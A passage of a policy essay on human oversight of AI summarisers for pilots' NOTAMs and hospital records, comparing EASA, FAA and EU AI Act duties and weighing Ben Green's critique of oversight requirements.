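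In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, they include human-factors guidance for AI that assists people and for AI that works with them as a team. The flight version would presumably count as AI that assists people. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. The 2025 document is only a proposal, so airlines don't have to comply with it.

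In a 2026 paper, EASA calls for a "clear and workable human role", including training, alerts and a way to override the system. It adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Users should also get an explanation, suited to the situation, of the system's limits and assumptions.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes a stricter demand from the pilots' association ECA, which considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach their outputs. This standard would be hard for any LLM to meet. For a summary, though, being able to compare the text with the official notice seems more useful than being able to follow the model's calculations.

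Dieter, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual flight deck crew assistance utilizing artificial intelligence methods to interpret NOTAMs*, interviewed ten pilots about such a tool. All ten said that pilots would have to understand what the AI does before using it on the flight deck, and the paper lists training in how it works among the pilots' expectations. Three either questioned who should be responsible for its errors or thought pilots should not be. The pilots also wanted the system to explain its decisions without making them question everything again. Ten interviews can't show how pilots would behave, but this last wish is a reason not to assume that pilots who are given an explanation will check the output.

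US rules require the pilot in command to "become familiar with all available information concerning that flight" before it begins. The FAA's *Pilot's Guide to a Preflight Briefing* (2021) accepts that pilots may meet this duty by briefing themselves online, and that outside companies may offer the briefings. The guide isn't binding, and it predates LLM summaries of NOTAMs.

The rule doesn't mention summaries either, but an official notice one tap away is plainly "available", so a pilot who landed on a closed runway because the app had misread the notice would have a weak defence. The rule therefore gives the pilot a strong reason to check, but it gives the app's maker no reason to do so.

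An FAA guide advises pilots to be familiar with any disclaimers about the accuracy of commercial services. For ClearNOTAMs, pilots might have to decode the warning that ForeFlight hid in its joke NOTAM. The guide gives a better warning about notices sent to the cockpit by data link, which may not include all of those in a preflight briefing and mostly cover only the past 30 days. A pilot who reads this knows which notices could be missing and where to find them.

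### One summariser under each set of rules

| Version and place | What the company must do | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ward, EU, high-risk | Disclose tested accuracy and limits, and design for effective oversight (from August 2028) | Assign competent, trained people with authority and support (from August 2028) |
| Ward, EU, not high-risk | Support its own staff's AI literacy | Support its doctors' AI literacy |
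| Ward, US, not a device | Let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations | Nothing under the device test |
| Flight, EU, not high-risk | Support its own staff's AI literacy | Support its crews' and dispatchers' AI literacy, alongside ordinary aviation training |
| Flight, US | Nothing under the preflight rule | Make sure dispatchers give captains all available information on airport conditions that may affect safety |

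In the EU, the ward version is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally is one, while software that only stores and retrieves records is not. The company might argue that a summary is just a shorter record, but this argument seems weak because the summary determines which results the doctor notices.

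For the flight version, the main question is whether it is a "safety component" of a regulated product. Under the 2026 amendment, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, and tools meant only for user assistance or convenience do not count. To avoid this classification, the company could advertise that the app saves time and not mention the hazards it helps pilots notice. This might not work, because the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people. However, an app on a pilot's own tablet may not be a component of a regulated product.

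### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

The case for these duties is that without them, many employers would buy the tool, tell staff to be careful and do nothing more. Article 13 would require companies to measure and disclose accuracy, which a single hospital can't easily do itself. Disclosure could help users, since Skitka's students chose sensibly between unequal sources when they knew how often each was right. Article 26 would give doctors grounds to demand training and time. The Berlin students' practice with a failing aid suggests that some training works.

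Ben Green thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the overseeing expected of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company can then blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

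Good evidence supports the first objection. The physicians in Biro's simulation were competent and free to rewrite any draft, yet they missed most of the errors. Wrong advice misled the Lahore physicians despite their training. A hospital could cite the same competence, authority and training as evidence that it had complied with Article 26.

However, Green was writing about tools such as risk scores for criminal defendants, and a judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. A pilot can open a notice and see which runway is closed, so Green's objection seems too strong when a summary names the wrong runway. It seems about right when the software has hidden a closure at the bottom of a list. Imperfect oversight can also be good enough. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers even though they presumably missed some of its errors.

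There is less evidence for the second objection, because it is hard to observe which tools a government would have rejected without an oversight rule. The US test for medical software comes close to what Green describes. A product can avoid device regulation because its maker *intends* clinicians to review its advice, and the FDA suggests testing this with users only "in some cases". If clinicians don't review the advice, they get less protection from the regulator and little from their own checks.

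Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to show that its use is justified and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit this evidence for public approval. Public approval makes more sense for a welfare office than for an airline, but the demand for evidence applies to both. For urgent decisions, the FDA takes a small step toward this standard by not accepting a review that the clinician has no time to carry out.

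Article 14 could go further, depending on how the delayed standards define "effectively". If a manual and a training record are enough, Green's criticism will apply to the AI Act too. If the standards require a test, a high-risk system that people can't oversee could not lawfully be sold. The company might have to plant 100 realistic errors, including omissions, in the work of many users with a normal workload. If the users caught at least 88, a regulator could be 95% confident that the true detection rate was above 80%. System logs and the first drafts that California requires police to keep wouldn't provide this evidence, because they can show what a person changed but not which errors that person missed.
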